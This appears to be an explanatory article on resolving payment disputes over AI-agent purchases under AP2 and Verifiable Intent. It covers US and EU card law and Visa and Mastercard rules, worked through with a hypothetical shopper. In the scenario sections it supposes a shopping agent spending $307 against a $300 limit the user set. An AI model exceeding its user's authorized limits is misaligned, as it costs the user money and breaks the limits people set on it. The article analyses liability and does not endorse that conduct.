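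### Checking the records after a purchase

By the time of a dispute, the records are on several companies' computers. AP2 lists who may be able to supply them:

| Records | Possible suppliers |
|---|---|
| Checkout mandate and its receipt | Shopping agent, merchant |
| Payment mandate and its receipt | Shopping agent, credential provider, network, merchant's payment processor |

The shopping agent is the only party on both lists, and its operator may be at fault. Ana is on neither list, so unless her phone kept copies, she depends on one of these companies to show her what she signed.

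The investigator, probably the bank or the network, then follows five steps:

1. Check the checkout mandate as the store should have done, including the signatures and Ana's limits on items.
2. Hash the store's signed order again, instead of trusting the hash that came with it.
3. Hash the closed checkout mandate and compare the result with the reference in the store's receipt.
4. Use the hash of the order to check that the payment mandate belongs to it.
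5. Hash the closed payment mandate and compare the result with the reference in the payment receipt.

If the store produced a $287 order after Ana complained, the second step would give a different hash from the one the agent signed.

If all five steps succeed, the records can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", according to AP2, but they don't determine who pays. VI's three layers contain no receipts, so on their own they show what Ana and the agent signed, but not whether the store accepted it.

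AP2's procedure also seems to have a gap. The fourth step refers to the rules for payment processors, which cover whether a payment belongs to an order, but the instruction to check the $300 limit is in the rules for the credential provider and the network. An investigator should also apply those rules, because otherwise a $307 payment could pass all five steps.

### What the law protects

No law in force in the US, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight chargebacks. Existing law still applies. In the US, Regulation Z covers credit cards and Regulation E covers debit cards. In the EU, national laws based on the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) cover both.

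| | US credit card | US debit card | EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorized if | The person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The person who made it had no actual authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The payer didn't consent to it |
| Most the cardholder can lose | $50 | $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days, then $500, with no cap on later payments if they miss the 60-day deadline | €50, or everything after fraud or gross negligence |
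| Time to report | 60 days from the statement | 60 days from the statement | 13 months from the payment |
| Who has to prove authorization | The card issuer | The bank | The bank, whose own record of the payment may not be enough |

Regulation E has an exception that may make customers liable when an AI agent overspends. If Ana gives her debit card to a friend who spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable under the official commentary until she tells the bank that the friend may no longer use it. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same principle to AI and calls the legal position between customers and banks "largely settled". Chargeflow considers it open whether an AI agent counts as the "person" in the rule, and found no guidance from the US regulator. Banks will probably make Goodwin's argument, but until a court or regulator accepts it, "largely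 settled" seems too strong.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments that the payer starts. The payer must use two of three kinds of proof: something they know, something they have, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Ana's phone and fingerprint would satisfy this requirement. But the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. VI's immediate mode fits that rule well, because Ana signs a final order, such as $5.99 of tennis balls from one store. In autonomous mode she signs a maximum, and it is unclear whether a European regulator would accept that as a specific amount.

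Treating the purchase as one that the merchant starts later, like a subscription charge, might avoid the problem. However, FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* points out that this requires an earlier payment that the cardholder authenticated with the same merchant, and there is none if the agent chooses a new store. Mastercard does not claim that VI complies with PSD2 and calls the specification's references to it informational.

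The European Commission proposed the Payment Services Regulation in June 2023 to replace PSD2's conduct rules, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025. The deal includes a long transition period, so the PSD2 rules still apply in December 2026.

A separate EU proposal does deal with agents. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether an agent confirms every purchase with them, only some, or none. Consumers would keep their rights whichever option they chose. If an agent's provider receives a fee for proposing a purchase, the agent would have to disclose that and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen not to confirm any purchases. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law takes effect, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

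### What Visa and Mastercard have published

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's clause-by-clause summary of the 24 October edition, the platform behind an agent must get the cardholder's consent, verify their identity, use only criteria that the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

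Under wording quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, the cardholder is responsible for whatever the platform does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". So a platform that ignores Ana's limit breaks Visa's rules, and Visa can disqualify it, but Ana may still owe the money. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability guarantee for purchases by agents. Both can be true if the guarantee covers theft and the responsibility clause covers an agent working for its own user, but it is unclear which applies to a purchase beyond the user's limits.

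Mastercard appears to have no public dispute rules for agent purchases. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's transaction processing rules do not address agents. In November, Chargeflow found nothing about disputes in the tools that Mastercard had added to Agent Pay on 30 September. One of those tools estimates the likelihood that an agent started a payment.

TinyFish also found no reason code for agents or field for a mandate in either network's public dispute guides. A store could presumably attach a VI record as an ordinary document, but no public rule determines how much weight Mastercard would give it. According to TechRound, American Express has gone further for cardholders by promising to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents.

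### Four disputes

The likely outcomes under current rules are:

| What went wrong | What the VI or AP2 records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen key | Valid signatures | The store or the bank, with a small share for Ana at most |
| The agent spent $307 on a $300 limit | The breach, and who should have stopped it | Unclear, but Ana is at most risk with a US debit card |
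| The agent bought the heavy racket | A purchase within the limits | Usually Ana in the US, or the store in the EU if she returns the racket in time |
| Nothing arrived | The order and the payment, but not the delivery | The store |

### A stolen key

Suppose a thief who knows Ana's PIN takes her phone and signs a mandate for a $900 stringing machine. Every signature is valid, so the records make it look as if Ana approved the purchase. Under US law, she would still owe at most $50 on a credit card, and the same on a debit card if she reported the theft within two business days.

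In the EU, the bank normally has to refund Ana by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. To make her pay the full $900, the bank needs evidence that she committed fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by taping her PIN to the phone. A valid signature isn't necessarily enough. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, Ana owes nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

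The bank and the store may disagree about who absorbs the loss. The store usually absorbs it in ordinary online fraud, unless the bank authenticated the cardholder through 3-D Secure. A Verifiable Intent signature gives the store similar evidence, but neither network has published a rule that gives it the same effect. There is a good case for one, because the bank enrolled the phone and can cancel the credential, while the store can do neither.

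If the thief steals the agent's key instead, the purchase has to stay within Ana's limits, so it looks even more like her own. The delivery address may then be the best evidence. A racket sent to a stranger suggests theft, but if it went to Ana's home, she will find it hard to show that she got no benefit, which both US rules require.

### An agent that exceeds its limits

The signed records are most useful to Ana when the agent breaks a limit. The open payment mandate has a maximum of $300 and the closed one is for $307, so she doesn't have to argue about what she said on Monday. The records also show that, under AP2, the bank should have refused the payment, as should the network if one took part.

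Ana may not get a refund even if she proves the breach. Under Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, she is liable for a debit card purchase even if the agent exceeded her instructions. She could reply that her bank knew in advance from the mandate that the agent had no authority above $300, which is more notice than banks usually get when someone lends a friend a card. No court or regulator appears to have considered this argument.

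With a credit card, the dispute may depend on whether the agent had apparent authority, which is based on what Ana led others to believe. Selective disclosure hid the $300 limit from Tennis Warehouse, so the store can reasonably argue that the agent seemed to have permission. The bank has a weaker argument because it received the limit and approved $307 anyway.

Ana may also have a claim against the agent's operator. Goodwin notes that following a network's rules doesn't protect a platform from customers' claims that it exceeded its authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying that AI providers should bear these losses. That was an opinion, not a rule. For small amounts, the operator's own refund policy will probably matter more, since a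 $7 loss isn't worth suing over.

### A wrong item within the limits

The heavy racket was on Ana's list and cost less than her maximum, so the records support the store. In a similar example from FBT Gibbons, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under Regulation E, that purchase probably counts as authorized because the consumer gave the agent access.

Credit cards give Ana slightly more grounds for a dispute. Regulation Z lets her dispute a charge for goods she didn't accept or that the store didn't deliver as agreed. A complaint about the racket's quality doesn't qualify if she keeps it. She has a better argument if she refuses it, though the store can answer that it delivered exactly the racket in the signed order.

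The signed order may also leave out the cause of the mistake. If the store's page falsely described the racket as light, or claimed that a cheaper one was out of stock, the order might still contain only the product's name, ID and price. Ana would need a saved copy of the page the agent read.

In the EU, Ana may not need to prove anything, because consumers can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The store would refund the racket, and she would usually pay to return it. This right doesn't cover plane tickets, so it wouldn't help in Goodwin's example of an agent that follows all the passenger's instructions but books a connection with one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger might miss the second flight.

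### A merchant that doesn't deliver

If the racket doesn't arrive, Ana doesn't dispute that she authorized the payment. Her mandate, the store's signed order and the receipts show what she bought, that the store accepted the order and that the payment went through. They don't show whether the racket arrived, because AP2's receipts record only whether a mandate was accepted or rejected. To prove delivery, the store still needs the usual evidence, such as a carrier's tracking record or a delivery signature.

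With a US credit card, non-delivery counts as a billing error. The issuer must resolve it within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days, and Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, so Ana would rely on the card network's chargeback rules. In the EU, consumer law requires the store to deliver within 30 days unless the parties agreed on another date, and the store bears the risk until Ana has the goods. If the store has gone out of business, its acquirer usually bears the loss.

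A parcel that arrives at the wrong address is a harder case. If the agent gave Tennis Warehouse a stranger's address, the store can prove that it followed the order, and Ana's mandate contains no delivery address to compare with the one in the order.

All four outcomes apply to card payments. FBT Gibbons warns that stablecoin payments through x402, one of the options in Agent Pay for Machines, give consumers no built-in way to reverse a charge. Ana could sign the same mandate and have just as much evidence, but no bank would have to refund her.

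### Firm evidence or a weaker claim

Merchants want records like these because they fear false or careless claims. A consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to call it a delivery failure, a risk Goodwin describes as "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". Eaton, of the dispute company Chargebacks911, told TechRound that merchants with an evidence trail will resolve such disputes "in minutes", while the others will lose the revenue and pay a fee. Chargebacks911 sells help with disputes, and Eaton's estimate seems optimistic because the networks have no agreed place for the evidence. In Fourez's announcement of VI, Fiserv's Sanjay Saraf said VI would help merchants "strengthen dispute outcomes".

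In June, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, raised unresolved risks in agent payments. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* warns that gaps in liability could expose banks to large-scale demands for refunds. The law firm expects the regulator to look first to the regulated company, such as the card issuer, rather than the AI agent. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit card details that customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

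Consumers are at risk if a bank treats a valid mandate as sufficient reason to reject their claim. Rust (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, calls US protection for scam victims "at best thin", because the law on electronic transfers gives consumers rights only against unauthorized payments. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked Congress to keep existing protections, watch how they apply to AI agents and reject any "safe harbors" for industry. Neither was writing about VI, but a rule that a correctly signed mandate always defeats a cardholder's claim would be the kind of safe harbor the center opposes.

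Such a rule would be wrong in the stolen-phone case, where every signature is valid but Ana approved nothing. It would be more reasonable when a customer claims never to have allowed any purchase, but the records show otherwise and the racket is in their house. Without VI, Ana would find it harder to prove the $300 limit, because the operator would control the only log. A mandate is therefore good evidence of what her phone signed and can help either side, as long as the bank must still consider theft, misleading product pages and non-delivery.

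### Keeping and joining the records

The agent's closed mandates last about five minutes in VI, but companies may need copies for over a year. AP2 leaves retention periods to others. Visa's 120 days for order confirmations is much shorter than the 13 months European cardholders have to report an unauthorized payment. A bank investigating a claim after a year might find that the store and the agent's operator have both deleted the order.

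Finding the records could also be slow. AP2 suggests a future service that would use the "transaction_id" in the payment mandate to fetch the checkout mandate automatically. That would help a bank that has the payment but not the order. But the network sees this ID for every purchase, so without strict access rules it could look up what everyone bought.

A dispute undoes some of the privacy Ana had at checkout, because an investigator following AP2's procedure sees both her order and her $300 limit. VI's optional summary of her prompt could reveal more, such as her sore elbow.

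If the companies later deleted a sensitive field that the recipient saw, the "sd_hash" check would fail. Fourez says that companies can verify details in a dispute without exposing sensitive information beyond that process. Selective disclosure can limit what each party receives, but keeping the joined record inside the dispute process depends on the companies' conduct. The National Consumer Law Center wants legal limits here, including a ban on using or selling consumers' data for other purposes.

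Investigators could often work with only half the records, but AP2's dispute procedure calls for both halves in every dispute. The payment mandates are enough to show that a $307 charge exceeds a $300 limit, and the store's order is enough to show what it should have delivered.
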